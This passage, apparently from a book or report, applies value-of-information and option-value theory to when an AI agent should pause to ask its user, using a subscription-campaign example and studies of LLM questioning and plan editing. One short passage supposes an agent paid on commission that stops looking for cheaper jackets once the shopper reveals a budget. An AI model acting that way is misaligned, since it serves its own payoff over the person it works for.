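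### Deciding after the result

An agent that presses ahead still takes the finding into account. After a data error, its best guess is that the manager wants the other work, and the 7.6 in the table is for an agent that does that work. An agent that built the campaign anyway would get 4.4 in that case.

| Policy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Build the campaign whatever the analysis finds | 7.48 |
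| Use the finding, but never pause | 8.12 |
| Always pause after the finding | 9.00 |
| Pause only for poor support or a data error | 9.30 |

An agent that never asks the manager anything still gains 0.64 from using the information in the analysis. All of that gain comes from the fifth of cases in which the data are wrong, where switching to the other work gains 3.2. Pausing every time to ask adds another 0.88. Pausing selectively adds a further 0.3, because half the time it avoids a question that would have lost 0.6.

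The agent should wait for the result of the analysis before deciding whether to pause. If it had to decide beforehand, it would compare 9.00 with 8.12 and choose to stop, which is the better of those two policies. But it loses nothing by waiting here, since it has to do the analysis anyway and doing so leaves all its options open. Some other questions are better asked before the work starts.

The same reasoning applies to the manager's instructions. "Don't bother me" yields 8.12 and "check with me after the analysis" yields 9.00. "Check with me unless it's price" yields 9.30, but it requires the manager to foresee the causes.

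### Why confidence is a poor trigger

A simpler rule would be to ask whenever the agent's confidence in its best guess falls below some level, such as 90%. In the example, the agent is 95% confident after finding that price was the cause, 70% after a data error and 50% after poor support, so it would pause in the right places.

It works only because 90% happens to suit these payoffs. With two possible wishes and a perfect reply, the value of asking is the chance of being wrong multiplied by 8, the difference in payoff between right and wrong work. The agent should therefore ask when its chance of being wrong is above 1/8, which means its confidence is below 87.5%. This threshold changes with the payoffs.

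A rule of asking only when the agent is less than 90% sure would give the wrong answer in both of these cases. In the first, the wrong work is worth −20, perhaps because an unwanted discount would lose money on thousands of loyal customers. If price is the cause, the agent is still 95% sure that the manager wants the campaign, but building it now has an expected utility of only 8.5. A reply is worth 1.5, so the agent should ask. In the second, the two pieces of work overlap so much that even the wrong one is worth 9. If the agent finds that poor support is the cause, it has only a 50% chance of guessing what the manager wants, but a reply is worth only 0.5, so it should press ahead.

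*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model playing two guessing games. Naming an animal correctly earned 1 point, diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In the animal game, an agent using the value of information stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. An agent using a 90% confidence threshold would have needed nine more questions to reach the same guess, losing 0.45 points for added confidence worth 0.35. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked four more questions, losing another 0.2 points, and changed the diagnosis to constipation. Both games were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the difference between the rules matters.

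Confidence also doesn't measure how much the agent would learn by asking. Managers misread questions, and Slovic's gamblers gave conflicting answers to questions that should have been equivalent. Suppose the manager's reply is correct only 80% of the time. Following it then yields 8.4. After a finding of poor support, that is 2.4 better than guessing, so the agent should still ask. After a data error, it is only 0.8 better, which is no longer enough to justify asking.

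If price is the cause, the manager's reply is worth nothing because it cannot change the agent's decision. Even if the manager asked for the other work, the agent's probability that they really wanted the campaign would fall only from 0.95 to about 0.83, and the campaign would remain its best choice. By this calculation, the agent should not ask, which also avoids asking a question and then overruling the answer, something few managers would tolerate.

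### When can free information do harm?

None of these values is negative before accounting for the time, effort or money that asking takes. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, a rational decision maker never expects to lose by learning something before choosing if learning it takes no time, effort or money, and expects to gain if there is any chance that it will change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Hosiasson made a similar argument in 1931, as did Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note.

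Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. In the case of poor support, each reply has probability 0.5, so we multiply each payoff by 0.5.

| Action | If the reply is "campaign" | If the reply is "other work" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the campaign | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Do the other work | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Without a reply, the agent must pick one row, for a total of 6. With a reply, it can pick the larger number in each column, for a total of 10. Choosing column by column never does worse than choosing a single row, because the agent can still pick the same row every time. This holds for any number of actions and replies, even if the replies are sometimes wrong.

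Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision maker, whatever they value, exactly when adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second. This result is now called Blackwell's theorem. Silence is the extreme case, equivalent to a reply with so much noise added that it is useless. A one-word reply contains no more information than a full explanation that includes the word, so the explanation is never worth less to the agent, although it takes the manager longer to write.

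Several of the theorem's premises are doubtful when an agent asks a user a question, though some people take the theorem as a reason for agents to ask freely.

A pause always takes some of the user's time and attention, so the agent can't treat the information it gains as free. Once the agent subtracts that time and attention, the value of the pause can be negative.

Another assumption is that finding out doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to light it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, and Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. An agent does something similar if it waits so long for a reply about an advertising slot that someone else buys the slot.

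The decision maker must also learn correctly from the information, choose the best action afterwards, and know in advance that they will do both. Skyrms imagines two people who fail these conditions. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who learns the right lesson and then picks the worst option. Language models have more ordinary failings. For example, two of the models in *AcCoRD* got stuck in conversation.

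Good's theorem is also about one person choosing for themselves. An agent chooses for someone else, so the theorem protects the user only if the two share a goal. Suppose a shopper tells an agent that they would pay up to $200 for a jacket. If the agent earns a commission, it may stop looking for cheaper jackets. The theorem still holds for the agent, whose expected commission has not fallen, but the shopper would have done better not to mention the limit.

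The last premise, that the user's values stay the same, can fail when the user forms a new wish. Suppose that before seeing the figure on student cancellations, the manager values the original campaign at 10 and a student plan at 6. Seeing the figure changes these values to 5 and 10. If the agent pauses to show the figure, the manager will choose the student plan. Pausing then yields 6 − 1 = 5 by the manager's original values, and pressing ahead yields 10. By the later values, pausing yields 10 − 1 = 9 and pressing ahead yields 5. The formula for the value of information contains only one set of utilities, so it can't determine which of the two sets to use.

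A wish formed on seeing a result causes this problem only if the result changes what the manager cares about, for example by making them feel that students deserve a better deal. If the manager has always wanted to win back as many subscribers as possible, and the figure shows that students are the cheapest to win back, the manager has learned a fact and kept the same goal. The theorem then applies to the manager's own decision, provided the other premises hold, and seeing the figure cannot be expected to make them worse off. The agent may be able to tell the two cases apart by asking the manager the reason for the new wish.

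Even when the premise fails, the pause isn't necessarily harmful. The manager may want to decide such things personally, and that could be reason enough to stop. But the agent can no longer justify the pause by citing a theorem that free information never hurts.

### Two answers that help only together

Even when every premise holds, an agent can undervalue a question by considering it in isolation. Suppose the agent can prepare either a newsletter or a telephone campaign that offers former subscribers a free month. The newsletter is worth 6 whatever the manager thinks. The campaign is worth 10 if the manager is willing both to have people called and to give away a month, and nothing otherwise. The agent estimates a 0.5 chance that the manager is willing to do each, independently of the other. Asking a quick yes-or-no question subtracts 0.2 from the total value.

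Asking about the calls alone has no value, because the agent will send the newsletter whatever the answer. Even after a yes, the telephone campaign has only an even chance of being acceptable, so its expected utility is 5, compared with 6 for the newsletter. The same is true of asking only about the free month. But if the agent can ask both questions, a quarter of the time it will learn that it can produce work worth 10 instead of 6, a gain of 1 on average. It needs to ask the second question only if the first answer is yes, so asking lowers utility by 0.3 on average, leaving a net gain of 0.7. An agent that looks only one question ahead will never discover this gain.

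*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposed a method of this short-sighted kind. At each step, the program asks the question with the highest value of information, and it stops once the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a set level. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) extended the approach by treating the whole conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's utility function. The agent can either ask a question, which carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, or end the process with a final decision. It values each question by the best course of action that could follow, including further questions.

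Boutilier shows the difference with an example in which six possible outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighboring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the agent does not know which two the user loves. It can choose any neighboring pair and get one of the two at random, or it can choose a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75.

If the agent asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs remain possible. Choosing either pair is worth 0.725, the average of 0.95 and 0.5, which is slightly less than the safe option's 0.75. If the user does not love it, four pairs remain and the agent knows even less. No single answer can change the decision, so an agent using the short-sighted method asks nothing and takes the safe option. But two or three correct answers identify the pair and let the agent get 0.95. Each question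 subtracts 0.02, so asking reduces the gain of 0.2 by at most 0.06.

Planning this far ahead is computationally hard because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and questions. Boutilier had a program learn approximate values for the questions in advance. In a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, most of this learning took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The program could then choose a question in a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was rough, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In the ring example, it sometimes kept asking questions when it already had enough information to decide.

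An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by putting related questions in one message and valuing them together. In the telephone example, it would then count the full gain of 1. This does not work if the second question depends on something the agent hasn't found out yet.

Boutilier's approach can also account for the option of asking later, if the model includes what the agent will learn from its own work. In the 2002 version, the agent learns only from the user's answers. Boutilier also assumes there that the user's utility function never changes, and leaves the case where it does to future research.

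### Language models that calculate the value of a question

Dong and colleagues applied the calculation to language models without additional training. At each turn, the model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. The agent finds the action with the highest expected utility, and the model proposes a few questions with limited answers, such as yes or no. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer is and how its probabilities would change given that answer. The agent then calculates each question's value and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts. Like the method of Chajewska and colleagues, this one looks only one question ahead.

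Dong and colleagues tested the method with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in four domains. Two were the guessing games described above, with 100 animals and 15 diseases, which they scored together. In the third, the agent saw which flights a user had chosen in five rounds and had to predict the choice in a sixth. In the fourth, an online store, they removed details from the shopper's request, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt". They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

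They report that the method matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. To reach 18, they must have counted some small shortfalls as matches, such as 0.52 against 0.54 in the store. But the alternatives had one advantage, because the experimenters tried several thresholds and numbers of questions for each task and cost, then compared the new method with whichever had done best. Someone deploying an agent would have to choose a setting without knowing the results.

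The two largest reported gains come from the guessing games. Their combined score is equivalent to playing ten animal games and one medical game, with a maximum of 20 before penalties for asking questions. With GPT-4.1 and a low penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. However, an agent that asked a fixed 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each patient scored 14.40, so an agent gains little by being selective when the penalty is this low.

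With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05, the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative, asking five questions every time, scored 3.65. This is the advertised gain of 1.36 points in a "high-cost" setting. Another table in the paper gives 4.05 and 3.79 for what appears to be the same comparison, a gain of only 0.26. The method lost at higher costs. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28 for a confidence threshold, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96 against 0 for asking nothing.

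GPT-4.1 did worse than it would have by asking nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should do at least as well as one that acts immediately. Unless the result was bad luck, GPT-4.1 was overestimating what it would learn. It also responded weakly to the penalty for asking. When the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, its average number of questions in the animal game fell only from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

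The flight results are more encouraging, since the method beat every alternative with both models and at both penalties for asking a question. But the user in that task says at the start that their preferences are fixed, so the agent is uncertain about what the user already wants. None of the four domains tests whether an agent can recognize a finding that would change what the user wants. The experimenters also told the agent the value of each outcome and the penalty for each question, both of which a subscription agent would have to estimate.

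### Can the agent trust its own probabilities?

The method depends heavily on the model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues checked whether the model's top guess was right about as often as its probability implied. The probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes matter most. The value of a question also depends on how the probabilities would change after each answer, which this check didn't cover.

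In the subscription example, an error in the agent's confidence matters only if it moves the agent across the 87.5% line. After a finding of poor support, an agent that is 60% sure the manager wants the campaign will pause, just as it would at 50%. But an overconfident agent that is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure will value a reply at 0.4 instead of 2.4, press ahead, and lose 1.4 on average. Underconfidence leads to needless pauses.

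A model's predictions can also contradict its current estimate. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the manager wants the other work, and considers asking whether the manager prefers morning or afternoon emails, which has nothing to do with the choice of work. If the model predicts that it would be 90% sure after either answer, the formula gives the question a value of 1.6, and the agent will pause to ask it even though the answer is useless.

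Probability theory rules this out, since the agent's present probability has to equal the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely each answer is. Skyrms shows that a version of Good's theorem holds under little more than this condition. Developers can test for it without involving a user, by comparing the model's current probabilities with the average of those it predicts after each answer. They can also prevent the contradiction by having the model estimate only how likely each answer would be under each possible wish, then using Bayes' rule to calculate the new probabilities from those estimates. The email question would then have no value, because a manager who wants the campaign is as likely to prefer mornings as one who does not. This makes the probabilities consistent but not necessarily accurate, so developers would still need to compare them with what real users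 turn out to want.

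## Irreversible steps and the worth of keeping options open

Running the analysis leaves every option open, so the subscription agent can wait for the result before deciding whether to pause. But once an agent has deleted files or emailed ten thousand customers, a manager who then realizes they wanted something else can no longer have it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied this kind of choice by asking when it makes sense to develop wild land that nobody can restore afterwards.

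### Converting the customer records

Suppose the campaign needs the company's customer records in a new format, and converting them destroys details such as dates of birth and old complaints. The agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the manager will want the conversion, which is worth 10 if so and 0 if not. Keeping the original records would let the support team study the complaints, which is worth 4. The agent can convert today or wait until tomorrow, when a conversion would be worth 1 less because the campaign would start late.

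| What the agent does | Manager wants the conversion (0.6) | Manager does not (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert today | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, convert tomorrow | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Never convert | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the wish, then choose | 9 | 4 | 7 |

An agent compares the first three rows and converts today if it expects to learn nothing, but it should wait if it knows that the manager will decide by tomorrow. The odds and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because an answer is coming.

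Arrow and Fisher called the extra worth of not committing quasi-option value. As Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define it, it is the gain from being able to learn, given that one has not yet committed:

*Quasi-option value = expected utility of waiting and learning − expected utility of waiting without learning*

Here it is 7 − 5 = 2. Like the value of free information, it is never negative.

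An option can have value even if the user will probably never take it up. Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a partly hypothetical case about a perennial wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.1 billion and of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. The option value was still $0.33 billion, so developing at once would be right only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

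Fisher and Hanemann (1985, *Quasi-Option Value*) describe quasi-option value as a correction for planners who ignore learning. If such a planner values waiting at 5 and converting at 6, subtracting a quasi-option value of 2 from the value of converting, like a tax, leads the planner to wait, which is the right choice. But an agent that has already included learning in its value of 7 for waiting must not add the 2, because that would count the learning twice.

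The correction doesn't rule out irreversible steps. If the agent were 90% sure that the manager wanted the conversion, converting today would yield 9, while waiting for an answer would yield 8.5. The agent should then convert, even though quasi-option value would still be positive, at 0.5. In this example, it should convert today whenever it is more than 80% sure. If no answer were coming, the threshold would fall to 40%.

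The other figures can matter as much as the value of learning. If the support team's use of the records were worth 1 instead of 4, waiting for the answer would yield 5.8, and the agent should convert today. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option to learn affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about the forest's value did.

Two other conditions can remove the reason to wait. First, the manager may know no more tomorrow than today, in which case the agent gets 5 rather than 7. Second, waiting may itself do irreversible harm, as the OECD notes of decisions about global warming. For example, if the company's policy is to delete old customer records at midnight, an agent that waits will lose both uses of them.

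### Why it differs from the value of information

Quasi-option value resembles the value of information from the last section, but in this example quasi-option value is 2 and the value of information is 1. The baseline for the value of information is 6, because without an answer the agent would convert today. The baseline for quasi-option value is 5, because it is calculated as if the agent has held off.

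Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value is the value of information given that one has not committed. The baseline for the ordinary value of information includes the option of committing at once, so quasi-option value is at least as large. The two are equal if the agent would hold off even without an answer. If the agent would commit today even with an answer on the way, as when it is 90% sure, the answer is worth nothing, although quasi-option value is positive.

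An agent deciding whether to ask the manager should use the smaller number, 1, which is what the reply is worth. If asking also costs 1, as in the subscription example, pausing only breaks even. An agent that used the larger number, 2, would ask too often.

The investment literature has its own "option value", from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which adds to the confusion. It is the value of being able to act now or wait and learn, minus the value of having to act now or never. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that it was equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two differ. For the customer records, Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 7 − 6 = 1.

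### When only acting brings the answer

So far, we have assumed that the answer will come whether or not the agent converts any records. But a manager may need to see some records in the new format before they can say whether it will do. This is then a triggered preference, and nobody learns anything by waiting.

Suppose the manager needs to see only a tenth of the records. The agent converts that tenth today, for an expected 0.6, and gets nine-tenths of 7, or 6.3, from the rest. The total is 6.9, compared with 6 for converting everything at once and 5 for waiting. If the manager needed to see half, the total would fall to 6.5.

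Fisher and Hanemann (1985) give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to extract. They accept that in such cases the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development. But they doubt that these cases are typical, since people usually learn what a forest is worth by studying it rather than by cutting it down. An agent can often learn without committing too, by converting a copy instead of the original.

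Many steps are only partly irreversible. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defines flexibility in a way that covers them: one position is more flexible than another if a person can reach more new positions from it at any given cost. Suppose the agent could restore the converted records. If it converts today, it has a 0.4 chance of having to undo the work, in which case it gets the 4 minus the cost of restoring them. When restoring costs 1, converting today yields 7.2 and beats waiting. When it costs 2, converting yields 6.8 and waiting is better. The break-even cost is 1.5, so the agent needs an estimate of the cost of undoing each step more than it needs a list of forbidden steps.

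### Options for tastes a person may come to have

The agent can also be dealing with a manager who doesn't know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people in this position through the sets of options they choose to keep for later. In his model, a person values a set by the best thing in it under each taste they might turn out to have. Written with probabilities, the formula is:

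*Worth of a set = Σ P(taste) × (worth of the best option in the set under that taste)*

Suppose the manager is equally likely to end up wanting the campaign sent by email or by post. The right channel is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing.

| Channels still available | If the manager comes to want email | If the manager comes to want post | Worth of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 10 | 0 | 5 |
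| Post | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A manager who already knew which of two channels they would prefer would value having both available no more than having the better one alone. A manager who strictly prefers having both is therefore unsure which they will want later. If a manager tells an agent to get quotes for both, the agent has learned something about how sure the manager is.

A weakness of Kreps's method is that different lists of tastes can explain the same choices. Suppose a manager can use email, post or phone, and always prefers to keep more of these channels open. The manager may expect to want exactly one channel, without knowing which, and to find the other two equally useless, or may expect to rank all three, without knowing which will come first. Both lists can predict the same choices among sets of channels.

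Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by letting the sets contain lotteries. Suppose a set consists of email and a coin toss between post and phone. Adding a coin toss between email and phone is worthless to a manager of the first kind. It helps a manager of the second kind if they come to rank phone first, email second and post last, because the new toss cannot land on post. With enough such comparisons, only one list of tastes fits, provided each taste obeys the rules of expected utility. Dekel and colleagues call this list the person's subjective state space.

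It still doesn't show how likely each taste is. A manager who would give up a lot to keep the post option may think they will probably want it, or may think they probably won't but that it would matter enormously if they did. The difference doesn't affect the value of the options today, because the formula uses only the product of probability and worth. But an agent needs to separate probability from worth to predict which channel the manager will pick.

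### Flexibility that depends on a finding

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, adds events that everyone can observe. His example is a retailer who signs a contract with a supplier before knowing how much customers will buy. The contract can't depend on demand, which only the retailer will see, but it can depend on a public index of consumer confidence. It might let the retailer choose from one range of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. The retailer values the contract like this:

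*Worth = Σ P(event) × Σ P(taste, given the event) × (worth of the best option left open after that event)*

This formalizes a contingent preference, and the subscription example fits it. The events are the three causes, and each has its own probabilities for what the manager wants. Keeping both the campaign and the other work possible until the manager decides adds exactly as much value as a perfect reply would, because an open option is useful only to someone who will learn whether to take it. If keeping a contractor available for the other work costs 1, the agent should do so after finding poor support or a data error, and let the contractor go if the cause is price.

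The events also help separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters. Sadowski proves that this is possible if the events shift the probabilities of the tastes in sufficiently different ways and the probabilities of the events are known. With two possible tastes, two events are enough if they leave different odds, such as a 95% chance that the user wants the campaign if the finding is price and a 50% chance if it is poor support.

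However, part of the separation comes from Sadowski's assumption that an event changes only how likely each taste is, not how much an option is worth to a person with that taste. He shows that the earlier choices alone could never contradict this assumption. But a data error might well make the manager less likely to want the campaign and also make the campaign less valuable to a manager who still wants it.

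### Wishes nobody foresaw

All these models describe a person who acts as if they had listed every taste they might come to have. The manager who had never thought of students as a group had made no such list. Dekel and colleagues raise this problem with their own model, which is meant for people who can't foresee everything that might happen but treats them as having a coherent view of every way they might feel about the results. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether such a person really has unforeseen contingencies or whether the list is just a convenient description of their behavior.

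Suppose the support team has no use for the customer records, and nobody has thought of their only other use, finding students by date of birth for a summer plan. When the agent asks what else the records are good for, the manager says "nothing much," and the agent enters 0 instead of the correct 4. Waiting now appears to yield 5.4, so the agent converts. A method that values options by asking the user will always miss the value of uses the user hasn't thought of.

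For the same reason, choices between sets can't reveal an overlooked taste. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, therefore compare the options people want to keep with the ones they later pick. Someone who foresees all their tastes will meet two conditions. First, if they value adding an option to a set, they sometimes choose it. Second, if they sometimes choose an option, other than to break a tie, they valued having it in the set. A person who meets the first condition but not the second has overlooked something. The manager who saw no value in keeping a student plan possible, and later picks it, fits this pattern.

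In the model, such people overlook some possibilities but judge the relative likelihood of the rest correctly. If they will want email 40% of the time, post 40% and a student plan 20%, but overlook the student plan, they put the chances of wanting email and post at 50% each.

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested the theory on workers hired online to add three-digit numbers. Some contracts paid for reaching a low target, some paid for reaching a high one, and flexible contracts let workers aim for either. One flexible contract paid 20 cents for 20 sums and 40 cents for 50. Among workers who avoided plainly inferior choices, 48% were willing to pay for flexibility under at least some of the terms offered. Most also used the flexibility they had paid for. Excluding workers who were indifferent, 96% of those who used the low target had strictly preferred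 the flexible contract to one with only the high target, and 83% of those who used the high target had strictly preferred it to one with only the low target.

The other 17% used a target they had not been willing to pay for. An overlooked taste could explain this, but so could carelessness, and Dean and McNeill had already excluded almost half of their subjects for making inferior choices. The workers had also tried the task under assigned contracts before choosing their own, so they were unlikely to discover a wish they had never imagined, though they may not have known how energetic they would feel. The experiment therefore supports the model for foreseen tastes but provides little evidence about the manager and the students.

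Testing one manager for overlooked tastes is hard because, as Ahn and Sarver point out, people learn about a contingency once it has happened, so the manager will think of students next time. Developers could instead count how often, across many users, people ask for something an agent has already thrown away. An agent could then use that frequency as the probability of "some use nobody has mentioned" when it values the original records. The count wouldn't measure how much the loss mattered, just as later choices in Ahn and Sarver's model reveal how often an overlooked taste occurs but not how strong it is.

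People may also suspect they have overlooked something without knowing what, as when they keep old paperwork just in case. Ahn and Sarver consider this more realistic than complete unawareness but do not model it.

### What open options cost

In Kreps's model, a larger set of options is never worse than a smaller one. Taken alone, this would mean that an agent should keep every option open for as long as possible and never finish anything.

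The first drawback of waiting is delay. In the example, converting a day late loses 1. If it lost more than about 2.7, the agent should convert today even if the manager's answer is on its way. The loss from delay has to include everything the delay holds up. If the agent can't write the letters or book the printer until it has the converted records, the campaign may slip by a week because of one unanswered question.

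Keeping options open also leaves the manager with more to decide. If an agent leaves five yes-or-no decisions for the manager to make together, there are 32 possible plans, and the manager can't make the decisions one at a time if they affect one another.

Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer fewer options, and they mention the difficulty of analyzing large sets as one reason. Other reasons are temptation and the usefulness of commitment in dealing with others, as when a printer gives a discount for a firm order. Dean and McNeill found little sign of such preferences among the workers they analyzed, 94% of whom never strictly preferred a smaller set. But those workers were choosing between two targets for a few cents, which takes hardly any thought.

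An agent can limit these drawbacks by leaving only some decisions open. If four of the five are easy to undo, it can make those itself and ask the manager only about destroying the original records.

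## Showing a plan or draft, and being corrected afterwards

An agent that makes easily reversed decisions on its own relies on the manager to object when it gets one wrong. It can show the manager a plan or a one-page outline of the campaign before doing the time-consuming work, or it can do the work, hand it over and redo it if the manager objects. Either way, the manager has something concrete to react to, and the agent doesn't have to think of the right question.

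### Plans as something to react to

Planning software traditionally takes a list of goals and returns a schedule. In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith (2012), who worked at NASA, argued that many people don't have such a list until they have seen some plans. During a Mars rover's first year, its scientists and engineers met every Martian night to plan its next day. They wanted more measurements than the rover's energy, time and data storage allowed. Some requests also conflicted, since a photograph needs good light and an infrared spectrometer needs cold and dark. At first, the scientists did not know what was achievable or how much each goal mattered to them. They worked this out by proposing and examining options, and only then handed over a list of goals. Smith wanted the software to produce plans from the beginning of that process.

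Smith expected that asking the scientists directly about their preferences would annoy them and make slow progress, partly because people may not be aware of some of their preferences or of what those preferences imply. Showing plans is closer to example-critiquing, the method that helped students find housing. The scientists picked out parts of a plan to keep or change, as in "keep these three activities, but do the first before 4pm", and rarely chose one whole plan over another. To support this, a planner has to offer plans that differ in important ways and explain its choices. For example, it might explain that moving an activity to 4pm would mean photographing a certain rock in shadow.

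Smith argued from experience with the rovers and reported no experiment, but the argument applies easily to the subscription example. The manager may answer yes to "Do you still want the campaign?" without picturing it in much detail. The problem is hard to miss in an outline that shows a discount code going to thousands of people who left after complaining about support.

The earlier calculation for unreliable replies shows roughly how much the outline is worth. After a finding of poor support, following a reply that is right 80% of the time yields 8.4 before any deduction for asking. If seeing an outline made the manager's reply right 95% of the time, following it would yield 9.6. The agent should then make the outline if the deduction for drafting and reading it is less than 1.2 above the deduction for asking the plain question. If the manager would answer the plain question reliably anyway,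 the outline adds nothing.

### Letting users edit the plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system for doing tasks on the web. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language and does not start until the user has edited or accepted it. A task can take hours, so a misunderstanding is much quicker to fix beforehand. Users may also know things the agent doesn't. For example, someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop might know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it, and delete the step that sends the agent to Amazon.

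Twelve people tried the system on three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, saving a website's tuna appetizers to a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Seven edited plans in advance to add their own preferences. But ten also changed something after the agent had started, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have a set idea of what to do and didn't adjust when they added an option.

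*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that five participants in these sessions added dishes to the order after seeing what was on offer, and others changed the format of the output after seeing it. No plan could have brought out these wishes, because the step "add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart" doesn't show the rest of the menu. A plan lets users mention preferences they already have, but triggered preferences only form once users see a result. If the subscription agent showed the manager a plan before the analysis, it would read "find the cause, then build the campaign", and the manager would approve it because it matches the request. A plan written after the analysis would be much more useful.

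Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on 162 general research questions. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written method for solving each question. This is weak evidence for reviewing plans, because the simulated user could also help midway and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor that lets users go back and forth between planning a research task and carrying it out. An agent proposes steps, such as finding papers and then summarizing their methods. The user can rewrite a step, take it over, or run the steps one at a time and correct each output before starting the next. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa on open questions from their own projects and compared it with a chat window connected to the same agent. Their median rating for ease of steering the agent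 was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly.

The researchers made 28 edits to 86 steps, so they left most steps as the agent had written them. They made some changes only after seeing results. One reran a search to cover their preferred venues and then changed the later steps. Another read the agent's summaries and added a step asking what to pursue next. A few did not want a full plan for brainstorming, because they couldn't decide on the next step until they had seen the result of the last one.

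The chat window lacked several of Cocoa's features, so the study can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan in advance from the benefit of stopping between steps. It also provides no evidence that the extra control led to better research.

### Acting first and redoing the work

Suppose the subscription agent finds poor support, so its guess about what the manager wants is wrong half the time. Asking first yields 10 − 1 = 9. If the agent does the work without asking, the manager can send it back, and redoing it subtracts 1 for delay and attention. A manager who always notices the wrong work gets 10 half the time and 9 the other half, for an average of 9.5. Acting first is better here because the manager loses 1 only when the guess is wrong, instead of every time.

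Now suppose that the manager notices the wrong work only 75% of the time. Otherwise it stays in place and is worth 2. A wrong guess then yields 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, and acting yields (10 + 7.25) / 2 = 8.625, which is worse than asking. If *n* is the chance that the manager notices, the two options are equal when:

*½ × 10 + ½ × [9n + 2(1 − n)] = 9*

The left side simplifies to 6 + 3.5*n*, so *n* = 6/7, or about 86%. The agent should act first only if the manager would notice more often than that.

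The same calculation gives different thresholds for the other findings.

| Finding | Chance that the guess is wrong | Asking | Acting, if the manager always notices | Acting, if the manager notices 75% of the time | Noticing rate at which acting matches asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.05 | 9 | 9.95 | 9.86 | Acting is always better |
| Poor support | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.63 | 86% |
| Error in the data | 0.3 | 9 | 9.7 | 9.18 | 67% |

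After a data error, the agent should ask if the manager can't send the work back, since pressing ahead would yield 7.6. But if the manager can send it back and notices 75% of the time, the agent should press ahead.

After a finding of poor support, even a manager who notices everything should prefer to be asked a question if the loss from redoing the work would be greater than 2. That loss grows as the agent builds on a wrong guess. One researcher ran Cocoa one step at a time because changing the output of an early step meant rerunning all the later ones.

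Checking also takes time, and the manager has to check good work along with bad. If the time spent checking is worth more than 0.5, it outweighs the advantage of 9.5 over 9. Only the extra checking counts, because a manager who answers a question beforehand will probably still look over the finished campaign for mistakes.

### How often do people notice?

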